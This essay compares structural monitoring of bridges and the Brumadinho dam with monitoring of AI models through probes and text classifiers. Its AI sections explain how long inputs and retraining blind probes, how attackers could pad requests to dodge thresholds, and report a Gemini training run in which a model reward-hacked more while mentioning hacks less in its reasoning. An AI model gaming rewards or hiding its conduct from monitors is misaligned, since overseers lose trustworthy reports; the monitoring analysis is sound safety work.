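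Damage can therefore go undetected on a quiet night. In *A General Framework for Damage Detection with Statistical Distance Measures*, Jacobsen, Andersen and colleagues analysed vibration data from the S101 bridge in Austria, recorded while engineers deliberately damaged it. No traffic crossed the bridge during the test, so only the wind and the motorway underneath shook it. One of the damage indicators dropped temporarily after the engineers had started cutting tendons, the steel cables that keep the concrete in compression. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that it dropped because too little was shaking the bridge at night.

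### Temperature and damage on the Z24 bridge

The best-known measurements of these effects come from Z24, the Swiss bridge that engineers damaged before its demolition. For about a year beforehand, 16 accelerometers recorded its vibration every hour, while other sensors recorded temperatures in and around the bridge. The air temperature ranged from −9 °C to 36 °C.

*On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) puts the effect of temperature on Z24's frequencies at about 30% and that of the damage at about 7%. Salcher and Adam cite a lower figure for temperature, a variation of at most 17% over the year, from Peeters and De Roeck (2001), who analysed the original data. The two temperature figures may refer to different frequencies or different measures of the range.

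Brincker, Andersen and Zhang (2002), in *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge*, report the frequencies at each stage of the damage. These are some of their results for the first mode:

| State of the bridge | First frequency | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Before the damage | 3.88 Hz | |
| One pier lowered by 40 mm | 3.86 Hz | −0.5% |
| Pier lowered by 80 mm | 3.76 Hz | −3.1% |
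| Pier lowered by 95 mm | 3.69 Hz | −4.9% |
| Second reference measurement | 3.86 Hz | −0.5% |
| After the last tendons were cut | 3.83 Hz | −1.3% |

The second frequency fell by 7%, from 5.02 Hz to 4.65 Hz, when the engineers tilted the pier's foundation. Even the lower estimate of the temperature effect is much larger than these changes. A 17% change in the first mode's frequency is about 0.66 Hz, which is more than three times the largest drop in the table and 13 times the drop that remained at the end.

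That last drop is small considering what the engineers had done to the bridge. Brincker and colleagues point out that frequencies depend on stiffness, not strength, so a bridge can lose some of the steel that holds it together with hardly any change in its frequencies. Perfect temperature correction would not solve this problem.

The smallest differences in the table are also uncertain. Brincker and colleagues did not correct for temperature during the damage tests, because the tests were short and the temperature changed little. Yet the second frequency rose from 5.02 Hz to 5.06 Hz after the first 20 mm of lowering, although damage should have reduced it. Weather or measurement error presumably caused the rise, and either could have shifted the other readings by a few hundredths of a hertz.

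### Correcting for temperature

To correct for the weather, engineers record the bridge's frequency along with the temperature and other conditions, ideally for at least a full year. They then fit a model that predicts the undamaged bridge's frequency from those conditions. They set the alert threshold on the residual, the difference between the measured and predicted frequencies, instead of on the frequency itself.

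Peeters and De Roeck modelled the Z24 bridge's natural frequencies as a function of temperature. If a new reading fell outside the model's confidence interval, they inferred that something other than temperature was probably responsible. Bacha and colleagues now treat explicit correction for temperature and other outside influences, along with a check of the residuals, as signs of strong evidence in a bridge study. They rate studies that ignore these influences as weak.

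Consider an invented bridge whose frequency falls by 0.01 Hz for every degree of warming between 0 °C and 30 °C:

predicted frequency = 4.15 − 0.01 × temperature

Over the year, the undamaged bridge's frequency varies by 0.3 Hz, from 4.15 Hz on the coldest day to 3.85 Hz on the hottest. Damage then lowers it by 0.05 Hz. On a 10 °C day, the damaged bridge vibrates at 4.00 Hz, the middle of the normal range. An alert set at the lowest healthy reading, 3.85 Hz, would go off for the damaged bridge only on days above 25 °C. A limit three standard deviations below the yearly average would be even less useful. If temperatures were spread evenly over the range, that limit would be about 3.74 Hz, and the damaged bridge would not normally go below 3.80 Hz.

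Correction removes the seasonal swing. The model predicts 4.05 Hz at 10 °C, so the damaged bridge has a residual of −0.05 Hz. If the remaining scatter has a standard deviation of 0.01 Hz, the engineers can set the threshold at −0.03 Hz. The damaged bridge would fall below it on about 98% of readings and the sound bridge on about 0.1%.

The correction depends on an accurate temperature measurement. In this example, an error of 5 °C produces a residual of 0.05 Hz, as large as the effect of the damage. Such errors can easily happen, because the air and the bridge are often at different temperatures. O’Higgins, Hester and colleagues (2023), in *Minimal Information Data-Modelling (MID) and an Easily Implementable Low-Cost SHM System*, measured both temperatures on a 36-metre steel road bridge. The steel got much hotter than the air, which they attribute to sunshine on the girder.

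O'Higgins and colleagues used one accelerometer and two temperature sensors, which cost about £370 in total. After modelling the effect of the conditions, they could reliably detect frequency shifts as small as 0.01 Hz. This suggests that the scatter assumed in the example is realistic, at least for a bridge of this kind. It is less certain that a 0.01 Hz shift would reveal serious damage. They aimed to detect a 25% loss of stiffness in one part of a bridge, and relied on other studies and computer models to link frequency shifts to damage.

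The Z24 bridge provides a test with real damage. *Towards extraction of vibration-based damage indicators* (Limongelli, Chatzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that predicted a combination of the bridge's first four frequencies from the air temperature and the temperature at six points in the middle span. Its developers fitted the model to 1,500 readings from the first eight months and checked it on the later ones. Before the damage, the residual stayed within its limits apart from isolated outliers. After the damage, it stayed shifted, a pattern that a rule based on repeated exceedances detects well.

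This is encouraging, but many researchers who developed methods on Z24 data knew when the damage began. An owner who applies such a method to another bridge must choose the model and its threshold without that knowledge.

### Weather that the baseline does not include

A correction can fail when the weather is outside the range of the baseline. On the Z24 bridge, the relation between temperature and frequency followed roughly two straight lines with different slopes, and a baseline without frost would have included only one of them.

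The invented bridge has the same weakness, because its baseline stops at 0 °C. At −5 °C the formula predicts 4.20 Hz. If ice stiffened the bridge and raised its frequency by 12%, as on the railway bridge that Salcher and Adam cite, the actual frequency would be about 4.65 Hz. The residual of 0.45 Hz would be 15 times the alert threshold, even though the bridge is sound.

The engineers might ignore any rise in frequency, since damage normally lowers it. That would prevent this false alert but also hide real damage during the frost. A damaged bridge's residual would still be positive, at 0.40 Hz instead of 0.45 Hz, so the monitor would raise no alert until the thaw.

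Even a full year of data may be too little. If a severe frost occurs in one winter in ten, a one-year baseline has a 90% chance of missing it, and a five-year baseline still has a 59% chance. It is safer for the software to mark any reading taken outside the recorded range of conditions as unexplained, so that an engineer doesn't mistake it for damage or a clean result. Engineers can also use measurements that depend less on the weather, such as mode shapes, the patterns in which the bridge moves. Brincker and colleagues recommend giving mode shapes more weight when no temperature correction is available.

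### A correction that removes the damage

A correction that is too flexible causes the opposite failure, because it treats damage as normal variation. This can happen when engineers keep updating the baseline. Suppose that, to reduce false alerts, they compare each corrected reading with the average of the previous 30 days. If corrosion lowers the frequency steadily by 0.05 Hz over a year, that average matches the frequency about 15 days earlier, which is only 0.002 Hz above the latest reading. The alert threshold is 0.03 Hz, so the monitor would never raise an alert, however long the corrosion continued at that rate.

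A model that uses the date as an input can have the same fault, because it can fit slow deterioration as an effect of time. The risk is greatest if the damage had already started when the engineers collected the baseline.

Some methods, which Limongelli and colleagues call output-only, need no thermometers. They find the pattern in which the frequencies usually rise and fall together, and remove it. This works if damage produces a different pattern. On Z24, lowering the pier by 95 mm reduced the six measured frequencies by 2% to 6%, so removing an equal percentage change from all six would have left some sign of the damage. But if damage weakened a bridge evenly along its length, all the frequencies might fall together, much as they do in warm weather, and the method would remove most of the evidence.

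An owner can guard against this by continuing to compare new readings with the original baseline. Engineers can also subtract 0.05 Hz from part of the recorded data and run the correction again. If the residual hardly changes, the correction is too flexible.

### Probes and very long inputs

For an AI monitor, the equivalent of a hard frost is a kind of input that was absent from its training. Google DeepMind studied an example in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The researchers trained probes on activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes learned from 3,175 examples, nearly all short single prompts. The researchers then tested the probes on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to the model's limit.

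These inputs combined ordinary coding requests with large amounts of related open-source code. In the attacks, a harmful request appeared at the beginning, at the end or just before the last block of code.

Length matters because a probe calculates a value for every token and must combine them into one score. If it takes the average, 100 harmful tokens in an input of 900,000 carry 1/9,000 of the weight. If it takes the highest value instead, harmless tokens don't dilute the attack, but a long harmless input has far more chances to cross the threshold by accident, like the bridge with 40 sensors. Suppose each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a value above the threshold. A harmless input of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alert 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would cause one 59% of the time.

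The results for five of the probes show both problems:

| How the probe combines its values | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Sum of the highest values from 20 separate scorers | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
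| Average with learned weights, trained on long inputs too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

Google DeepMind selected the fourth probe for further experiments. A 10-token window is short enough that the surrounding code can't dilute an attack, and it reduces the influence of a single odd token, as Anthropic's 16-token averages do.

On short prompts, all five probes missed about 9% to 14% of attacks. On long inputs, two missed most attacks and another flagged most harmless requests. A company that tested only short prompts would have had little warning of these differences.

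Adding long inputs to the training data gave slightly better results than the selected design, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. As with bridges, adding the missing conditions to the baseline worked, but a better way of combining the values worked nearly as well and cost far less.

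The exact percentages are less certain than the large contrasts. To keep the test fair, the researchers removed long attacks based on requests in the training data, which left 436 out of 2,147. The selected probe's 3.03% miss rate is therefore about a dozen misses at most, and its 1.23% false positive rate is 10 of the 812 harmless long inputs. These inputs were also artificial, and a long session in which an agent runs commands and reads the results may affect a probe differently from a request attached to a large amount of code.

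Monitors that read text can also miss more attacks when the attacks are long. Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to act as a classifier, missed 6.06% of the long attacks. The smaller Flash Lite missed 55.41% of the long attacks and 11.37% of the short ones. Sending the selected probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Flash gave a lower overall error than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

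### New users, subjects and languages

The false positive rate can also change even when every input is of a familiar kind. The selected Gemini probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding requests, but 6.71% of harmless questions about security, such as how a past data breach happened. It flagged 11.48% of harmless conversations about security that ran over several turns.

Suppose 99% of a service's harmless traffic is ordinary coding requests and 1% is short security questions. At the Gemini probe's rates, the overall false positive rate is 0.76%. If several security companies sign up and short security questions grow to 20% of the harmless traffic, the rate rises to 1.90%. With ten million harmless exchanges a day, daily false alerts would increase from 76,000 to 190,000 without any change to the probe or threshold.

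Changes in use can also increase misses. The selected probe missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns, about three times its rate for short single prompts. The training data included only 41 such conversations, which may be part of the reason. If users moved from single questions to longer conversations, the company would probably miss more attacks.

The probe handled one change well. The researchers took harmless traffic from one Google product for training and from another for testing, and the false positive rate on the second was still only 0.7%. A new product doesn't always require a new monitor, but a company has to measure the existing monitor's errors on that product to find out.

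Language presumably matters too. A probe trained mostly on English may score the same request differently in Swahili, and an average error rate across all languages could hide a high rate in a less common one. The Gemini results separate errors by length, subject and number of turns, but not by language. A company that expands into a new country would need to check for both false alerts and misses in the languages used there.

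### Correcting an AI monitor for its traffic

An AI company could apply the bridge correction directly. It would record the length, language and subject of each exchange, work out how the monitor's scores for harmless exchanges depend on them, and set the alert threshold on the difference between the actual score and the expected one. This could mean separate thresholds for short and long inputs.

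The method is riskier for AI monitors than for structures because an attacker can choose the conditions. Frost masks corrosion only by chance, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack can deliberately paste a large amount of code around the request. If the company raised its threshold for long inputs to prevent false alerts, attackers would have a reason to make their inputs longer. The company therefore needs to test each adjustment on attacks as well as harmless traffic.

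Continual updating is also dangerous because it can hide a real increase in harmful exchanges. Suppose a company resets its threshold every week so that the monitor flags 0.1% of exchanges. If harmful exchanges rose from 0.01% to 0.2% of traffic, the monitor would still flag only 0.1%. Even if it ranked every harmful exchange above every harmless one, it would miss half of the harmful ones, and the company would see no increase in alerts. A fixed set of labelled examples avoids this problem because its correct answers do not change with the traffic. The company would need to keep the old examples when adding new ones.

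An AI company can sample new traffic quickly. If a new language makes up 1% of a service with ten million exchanges a day, the company has 100,000 examples after one day. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 100 of them would trigger false alerts. One person spending five minutes on each alert could review them in a little over eight hours. The resulting estimate of the false positive rate would be accurate to within about 20%, or somewhat less accurate if a few users produced most of the alerts. A bridge owner who takes a reading every hour has 8,760 after a year, but they cover only one cycle of seasons.

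This speed helps less with missed attacks. Real attacks in the new language might be too rare for the company to measure the detection rate, so it would have to write or translate examples.

Conditions on a bridge next January will probably be much like those last January, so a good correction for them can remain useful for years. Some AI traffic may also follow the calendar, for example during school exams, but changes such as the spread of coding agents or million-token inputs are not seasonal. A year of old traffic may therefore be less useful to an AI company than a week of new traffic, and the company has to keep checking the monitor for as long as people find new uses for the model.

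The company controls many of these changes. It decides when to accept longer inputs or launch in another country, so it can build test cases beforehand, as Google DeepMind did with open-source code. If the monitor does badly on those cases, the company can retrain it or arrange a slower check for such inputs before making the change.

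## Sensor drift, and telling a faulty sensor from a real change

Corrections for weather and traffic work only if the instruments are accurate. A bridge's gauges, cables and amplifiers can deteriorate much sooner than the bridge. When a reading looks unusual, engineers have to work out whether the bridge has changed or the sensor has. AI companies face a similar question when a monitor's alerts become more or less frequent, because they keep replacing both the monitors and the models being monitored.

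### How sensors fail

*Robust SHM* (Bartels, Potthast and colleagues, 2024) groups sensor faults by their effect on the data. The last column gives invented examples for a gauge whose reading should rise from 100 to 110.

| Fault | Effect on the readings | What the gauge shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | A constant error | 105, then 115 |
| Drift | An error that grows over time | 100, then 125 |
| Change of gain | Every value is wrong by the same proportion | 80, then 88 |
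| Noise | More scatter | Anything from 80 to 130 |
| Outlier | A single wild value | 100, then 900 |
| Complete failure | No usable reading | 100, then nothing |

Software can usually catch outliers, sudden noise and complete failures with simple rules, such as rejecting impossible values. Bias, drift and gain changes are harder to notice because the readings stay plausible, and the error may be tiny for months before it matters.

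Bartels and colleagues measured slow faults by attaching strain gauges to a plate of an alloy that hardly expands with heat. Over 282 days, a climate chamber exposed the gauges to temperatures from −10 °C to 50 °C and to dry and humid air. At intervals, the researchers brought the unbent plate back to 20 °C and 50% humidity, where the gauges should have given the same reading every time. Instead, both the average and the scatter grew:

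reading = 4.01√t ± (10.4 + 0.25t)

The result is in microstrain (millionths of the original length), and t appears to be in days. By the end, the average had moved by about 67 microstrain, plus or minus 81. Because the drift grows with the square root of t, half of it came in the first 71 days.

These errors are large compared with the strain that traffic can cause. Rizzo and Enshaeian describe measurements on the Commodore Barry Bridge in Pennsylvania, where traffic caused at most about 40 microstrain. However, the chamber was meant to speed up ageing, so a gauge on a bridge would presumably take longer to drift that far.

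Long-running programmes also lose instruments. At Dam I, a Brazilian dam that held waste from an iron mine, engineers installed 123 piezometers, which measure water pressure, over several decades. The Feijão Dam I Expert Panel's *Historical Instrumentation Data* (2019) includes readings for only 49 of them from the five years before the dam collapsed in January 2019. Another 33 had no readings after 2013, 20 were too new to include, and 11 had recorded heights that the panel could not verify. The remaining 10 had no measurements but were reportedly dry. A dry piezometer may still be working, so the 74 without included readings may not all have been faulty.

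Brazilian labour inspectors reported similar problems in the Ministério da Economia's *Relatório de Análise de Acidente de Trabalho* (2019). A list from 2017 recorded ten piezometers as destroyed, seven as not found and one as damaged. One piezometer was listed as destroyed for ten months, then had readings again in 2018. Somebody may have replaced it, but the records don't mention this, so nobody could tell whether the old and new readings were comparable.

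### Comparing a sensor with others

A faulty sensor's readings tend to be inconsistent with those of its neighbours, while damage often affects the readings of several sensors together. Bartels and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated steel beam, one metre long and fixed at one end, with two strain gauges near the fixed end and two accelerometers nearer the free end. They recorded the beam's response to a brief impulse for a minute under three conditions: with no fault or damage, with one gauge aged as in the climate chamber, and with the steel thinned from 12 mm to 10 mm in one place to imitate a crack.

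They then squared the correlations between the sensors and added up the squares. The total was much lower with the faulty gauge, but the crack hardly changed it. For example, suppose each of four sensors has a correlation of 0.9 with each of the others and 1 with itself. The table of correlations has 16 entries, and their squares add up to 4 + 12 × 0.81, or about 13.7. If one gauge's correlations with the others fall to 0.5, the total drops to about 10.4.

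But a correlation does not change when one set of readings shifts by a constant amount. A drift that takes months is practically constant over one minute, so the lower total in the simulation probably came mostly from the gauge's extra scatter. To detect drift this way, engineers need to compare readings over a much longer period.

To identify the faulty sensor, Bartels and colleagues trained a model to predict each sensor's readings from the other three. If a sensor's readings differ from the predictions, the sensor may be faulty. They say the approach still needs testing on cases where a sensor fails while the structure is also deteriorating.

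Bartels, Meyer zu Westerhausen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison on Sensor Fault Detection Techniques for SHM Systems*, later tested three ways of finding a faulty sensor on a real steel specimen. The specimen had nine strain gauges, one of which drifted while a machine repeatedly bent the steel. The Mahalanobis distance was the fastest and most accurate method. Linear regression was also very fast but very imprecise, and a neural network was fairly accurate but very slow.

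This distance measures how unusual a set of readings is, given how the sensors normally vary together. Suppose two gauges have a correlation of 0.95. If both read 1.5 standard deviations above average, the distance is 1.5, which is unremarkable. If one reads 1.5 standard deviations above average and the other is exactly average, the distance is 4.8, although neither reading would look suspicious by itself.

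It is unclear whether the same method would perform best on a bridge with many sensors and several faults. Kamali and colleagues used the same kind of distance as an index of damage, so an engineer who sees a large distance still has to find out whether the sensors or the bridge caused it.

Comparing neighbouring sensors can also mislead. Gauges from the same batch, attached with the same glue and exposed to the same sun, may drift together and still agree. A small crack under one gauge might change only that gauge's readings, and the software would report a faulty sensor.

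An instrument that works on a different physical principle is less likely to share a fault. In the ageing test, a laser measured how far the plate bent, independently of the gauges. Bridge engineers could similarly recalibrate a gauge by driving a lorry of known weight across the span. If the gauge once showed 40 microstrain under the lorry and now shows 30, while a laser measures the same deflection as before, the gauge's gain has probably fallen. This test would not reveal a constant bias, which cancels out when the engineers subtract the reading taken without the lorry.

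Sensor readings can disagree with engineers' predictions because the predictions are wrong. On the North Halawa Valley Viaduct in Hawaii, nine years of measured deflections didn't match the design predictions. Rizzo and Enshaeian report that the researcher who studied the deflections trusted the sensors and revised the model of how the concrete creeps and shrinks. The new predictions matched the measurements.

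Many automatic checks may also be too slow to prevent a false alert. *Innovating Bridge Health Monitoring* (2025) reviewed 36 studies on detecting abnormal bridge data and found that only 11 of the methods worked in real time.

### Resetting a gauge that drifts

Replacing a drifting sensor may be impractical. Rizzo and Enshaeian note that wireless sensors are fairly cheap, but the labour to replace them can be very expensive and sometimes dangerous. Engineers may therefore prefer to correct the drift in software.

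Suppose a gauge on an undamaged bridge drifts upwards by one unit a month and triggers an alert at 15 units. After 15 months, it will trigger a false alert. The engineers can prevent this by resetting the gauge to zero every month, but then a crack that adds one unit a month to the reading will never trigger an alert either.

Each reading is the sum of two unknown amounts:

reading = real change + drift

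A reset treats the whole reading as drift. With monthly resets, the monitor can then catch a crack only if it adds more than 15 units within a month, so the threshold limits the rate of change instead of the total change. Raising the threshold also hides slow damage. Engineers relaxed alarm levels in this way before the Nicoll Highway excavation in Singapore collapsed in 2004.

A safer approach is to keep the original readings and a running total of the corrections. In the example, the corrections add up to 15 units after 15 months, at which point the engineers could inspect both the gauge and the steel beneath it. Each drifting gauge would need one visit every 15 months, which may be affordable on a bridge with 40 gauges but not on one with 1,000.

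Rizzo and Enshaeian say there is no standard way to correct drift. They describe one method that groups sensors in clusters, rejects skewed data and resets the sensors to a shared zero line. If one of five sensors reads 15 and the others read zero, the most likely explanation is a fault in that sensor. But if all five read 15 because the pier beneath them has settled, resetting them to a shared zero would remove the evidence of the settling.

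An AI company that keeps adjusting its monitor's threshold to hold the number of alerts constant can hide a rise in misbehaviour in the same way. To see such a rise, it can also count how many alerts the original threshold would have raised, which takes little extra work if it stores the scores.

Unlike bridge engineers, AI companies can also check for drift by having a text classifier rescore a fixed set of old exchanges every month. If nobody has changed the classifier, it should give practically the same score to the same text. If the scores on the old exchanges are unchanged while alerts have doubled, the classifier has not drifted, and the users' requests or the model's answers must have changed.

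### Discrepant readings at Brumadinho

Engineers at Dam I, owned by the mining company Vale near the Brazilian town of Brumadinho, had doubtful readings shortly before the dam failed. On 25 January 2019, its face gave way in less than ten seconds. The released waste killed 270 people, including those still missing when the labour inspectors finished their report.

Vale had been automating its piezometers, and 46 of them began to send readings every five minutes on 10 January. According to the expert panel's instrument record, the list of data recorders had 50 entries at one stage of the transmission but only 46 at the next, so the new system assigned readings to the wrong piezometer for 17 of the 46 instruments. After the collapse, investigators could correct the data for 13 of them, but the January readings for the other four were lost.

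A mislabelled reading can be hard to recognise because it is a genuine measurement from somewhere else in the dam. The panel noticed that these readings did not fit the earlier trends. But according to the labour inspectors, the instruction at the dam was to ignore any reading that departed from the historical record. Like a monthly reset, this rule could hide a real change.

The records for a piezometer and a nearby water level indicator on the same terrace show water gushing out on 31 October 2018. All their other readings are "dry". The inspectors asked whether two wrong readings on the same terrace on the same day could be a coincidence. Agreement between two neighbouring instruments makes a real change more likely, though one person could have entered both readings incorrectly.

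World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) describes piezometer records that indicated water above the ground surface, and many records missing without explanation. Some readings exceeded the dam's "attention level" but were difficult to evaluate.

On 23 January, two days before the collapse, Vale, its auditor TÜV SÜD and a third company reportedly exchanged emails about the discrepancies and about five automated instruments that appeared not to be working. Plumb, writing for Reuters, attributed this to a television report on a TÜV SÜD engineer's testimony, which Reuters could not confirm. The engineer said he learned of the discrepancies only after the collapse.

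Vale's *Independent report confirms decrease in Dam I water level* (2019) says that the company learned on 21 January of configuration problems affecting four piezometers, and that all 46 piezometers gave correct information once the problems were fixed. The expert panel drew on the same consultant's report but counted 17 affected piezometers and four sets of lost readings.

Brazil's mining regulator, the ANM, saw the January data as evidence of danger. It said that two piezometers had reached the emergency level on 10 January and that Vale did not report it, according to International Business Times' *Brazil's Vale Failed To Report Dam Defects That Could Have Avoided Tragedy*. The ANM said that if Vale had reported the readings, it could have forced the company to take emergency measures that might have prevented the disaster.

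The mislabelling began on the same day, so the two emergency readings may have been errors. That is only an inference from the dates, and nobody could have been sure of it on 10 January. Manual measurements might have shown whether the readings were wrong. The labour inspectors asked Vale three times for its manual readings from January 2019 and never received any.

### Whether the collapse could have been foreseen

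Even perfect piezometers might not have given a warning. Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019) found in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure* that water levels in the dam were steady or slowly falling. They attribute the collapse to slow internal movement, combined with a loss of strength near the surface after heavy rain. The waste was brittle, so it could fail suddenly after very little movement.

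The panel found no apparent signs of distress before the collapse and said none of the instruments had detected a significant change. Satellite images showed the face of the dam sinking by less than 36 mm a year, which the panel considered consistent with normal settlement. Vale's lawyers appointed the panel, according to Claims Journal, but the panel's report is detailed enough for other specialists to examine its reasoning.

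The panel's conclusion is hard to reconcile with testimony from the operator of a radar that measured movement of the dam's surface. The labour inspectors quote him as telling a parliamentary inquiry that the radar had shown steady deformation since November. On 18 January the deformation covered about 1.5 hectares, up from a few hundred square metres. He reported this by email, and a colleague replied that the dam's other instruments were normal.

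Comparing instruments makes sense only if they work and would respond to the same problem. A dam can move without a rise in water pressure. The dam also had inclinometers, which measure sideways movement underground, but the September 2018 safety report had not interpreted their readings because they were not anchored in stable ground. Normal readings from these instruments were therefore only weak evidence that the radar was wrong.

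A later satellite study by Grebby and colleagues supports the view that the collapse was predictable. Petley (2021), in *Brumadinho*, explains that they found movement accelerating from late October 2018 and could, in retrospect, predict the collapse to within a few days. They used the inverse velocity method, which assumes that ground approaching failure at time T moves at a speed v that increases as follows:

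v = A / (T − t), so 1/v = (T − t) / A

Here t is the current time and A is a constant. A graph of 1/v against time is a straight line that reaches zero at T. For example, suppose the ground moves 1 mm a day and, 20 days later, 2 mm a day. Then 1/v has fallen from 1 to 0.5, so the line reaches zero after another 20 days.

A satellite radar specialist, commenting on Petley's article, argued that the variation looked like noise and that the same method would have predicted a collapse from many other stretches of the data. He also disclosed that his colleagues had published a study finding no warning signs, and that his company competes with one of the study's authors.

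One could test his objection by running the method on several years of data from many dams that did not fail and counting the false predictions. Until then, the satellite study shows that a warning may have been possible, but not that an engineer could have relied on one. The radar readings were stronger grounds for action because they were available before the collapse. With so many people working below the dam, even fairly weak evidence of movement would probably have justified moving them while engineers checked the instruments.

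### What changes in an AI monitor

AI monitors seldom drift by themselves, but their results can shift when a company changes the monitor or the model being monitored. Retraining the monitored model may change how it phrases its answers, and an unchanged text classifier may then score them differently. If the monitor is itself a language model, replacing it with a newer version may change which exchanges it flags.

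A company can check a new monitor by running it alongside the old one on the same traffic for a few weeks and reading the cases where they disagree. It should also check that each alert is linked to the right conversation and model version. Otherwise, a mistake like the one at Dam I could lead the company to investigate the wrong account.

Probes, which read the model's activations, are especially sensitive to retraining. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results. Retraining the model can change the activations while the probe's weights stay the same.

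Suppose a probe gives harmless exchanges an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The company sets the threshold at 2.33 to flag 1% of harmless exchanges. It then retrains the model without changing the probe:

| Effect of retraining | Harmless exchanges flagged | Harmful exchanges caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 95% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 3.4% | 99% |
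| The direction that separates harmful from harmless turns by 30° | 1% | 87% |
| That direction turns by 60° | 1% | 37% |

The rise in all scores is like a bias in a strain gauge, and the company would quickly notice that false alerts had more than tripled. A turn in the direction is more like a loss of gain. After a 60° turn, the probe misses most of the harmful exchanges, but the total number of alerts hardly changes because nearly all of them come from harmless exchanges. The company would notice the loss only if it ran labelled harmful examples through the new model and tested the probe on them. Stored activations from the old model would give the old scores.

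These figures are invented, and companies seem to have published little about how much ordinary retraining affects a probe. A company can avoid this uncertainty by training a new probe for each version of the model, which may be practical because most of Google DeepMind's Gemini probes needed only a few thousand training examples. But the new probe's scores may not be comparable with the old one's, so the company would still need a fixed set of test cases to tell whether the model's behaviour had changed.

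### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanied Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacks was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without properly completing the task. The run was not part of any production model.

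Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If hacks increased as much as the signs of hacking did, 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned 89 of them in its reasoning at the start and 80 at the end, while the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that could find only the mentioned hacks would have recorded a 10% fall in cheating when cheating had risen by about a quarter, and a simple count of hacking terms would have been even more misleading.

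In a comparable run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often throughout training once its reasoning was hidden, presumably from the system that assigned the penalty. This suggests that the penalty caused the change. OpenAI's penalties for "bad thoughts" had a similar effect. Google's run was small, so the effect in a full-scale model could be larger or smaller.

The effect resembles a gauge losing gain, except that the training meant to reduce the misbehaviour also made it harder to detect. Google could see the problem because it separately measured signs of hacking in the solutions. A company that monitored only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working.

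Model versions also differ in how far they can control their written reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control than any current model, but that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. A company that changes models should therefore test this ability again before relying on a monitor that reads the reasoning.

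## Testing a monitor with planted damage

A company that replaces its model or its monitor must measure again how much misbehaviour the monitor catches, and there are rarely enough real failures to do this. Bridge owners have even fewer. If a bridge develops one serious crack every ten years, measuring a detection rate from real cracks would take centuries, and hardly any owner will let researchers damage a bridge that is still in use. Engineers therefore plant damage in a copy of a bridge part, or in a bridge that is about to be demolished, as they did with Z24, and check whether the monitor detects it.

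### Steel specimens on the US 30 bridge

The US 30 bridge near Ames, Iowa, rests on only two steel girders, so it could collapse if one fails. Its weak points are the web gaps, short strips of the girders' vertical plates just below the deck. When a lorry crosses, the girders sink by different amounts and bend these strips into an S shape, which can eventually crack them.

Iowa's transport department wanted a monitor to detect such cracks but prohibited damage to the bridge. The Bridge Engineering Center's *An Experimental Validation of a Statistical-Based Damage Detection Approach* (2011) describes a workaround by researchers at Iowa State University. They built two steel specimens with the same plate thickness and welds as the web gaps, anchored them to the concrete at the end of the bridge and connected them with a steel strut to a stringer, one of the beams that support the deck. Passing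 lorries bent the specimens much as they bent the girders, but a broken specimen could not endanger the bridge.

Strain gauges on the bridge and the specimens recorded the strain range, the difference between the highest and lowest strain as a lorry crossed. To reduce variation, the software used only readings from heavy five-axle lorries in the right-hand lane. The researchers collected at least three weeks of readings from each undamaged specimen as a baseline.

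Traffic strained the specimens less than it strained the real web gaps and would not have cracked them in a reasonable time, so the researchers attached a motor with off-centre weights and shook each specimen at roughly 60 to 70 cycles a second. They had cut a tiny notch in the first specimen where they expected a crack to start, but after about an hour the steel cracked elsewhere. By the time they noticed, the crack in the top plate was about 7 inches (18 cm) long.

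They cracked the second specimen in stages. About 18 minutes of shaking produced a crack of 1.25 inches (32 mm), two more minutes extended it to 1.50 inches, and another 3.25 minutes extended it to 1.75 inches. After each stage they recorded between 551 and 952 heavy lorries. The software averaged the results in groups of ten lorries, and the average for the gauge nearest the crack was outside its limits in every group at all three crack lengths.

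The researchers then took new baseline readings and ground away about 5% of the plate's thickness around one gauge to imitate corrosion. A neighbouring gauge exceeded its limits in 43% of groups, apparently because the grinder had removed more steel around it.

Gauges far from the specimen also raised alerts. With the 1.75-inch crack, a gauge on the north girder was outside its limits in 34% of groups, and one in a web gap of the south girder was outside its limits in 60%. The researchers attributed these alerts to the way the software combined the gauges' readings. It predicted each gauge's reading from each of the other gauges' readings, then added the errors into one score per gauge.

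For example, suppose there are 40 gauges, and each of a gauge's 39 errors normally has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, a gauge's score has a standard deviation of √39, or about 6.2, so a limit of three standard deviations is about 19. A crack beside one gauge might shift its error with every other gauge by 20. That shift alone exceeds the limit, and it is included in every other gauge's score, so all 40 gauges may raise alerts about one crack.

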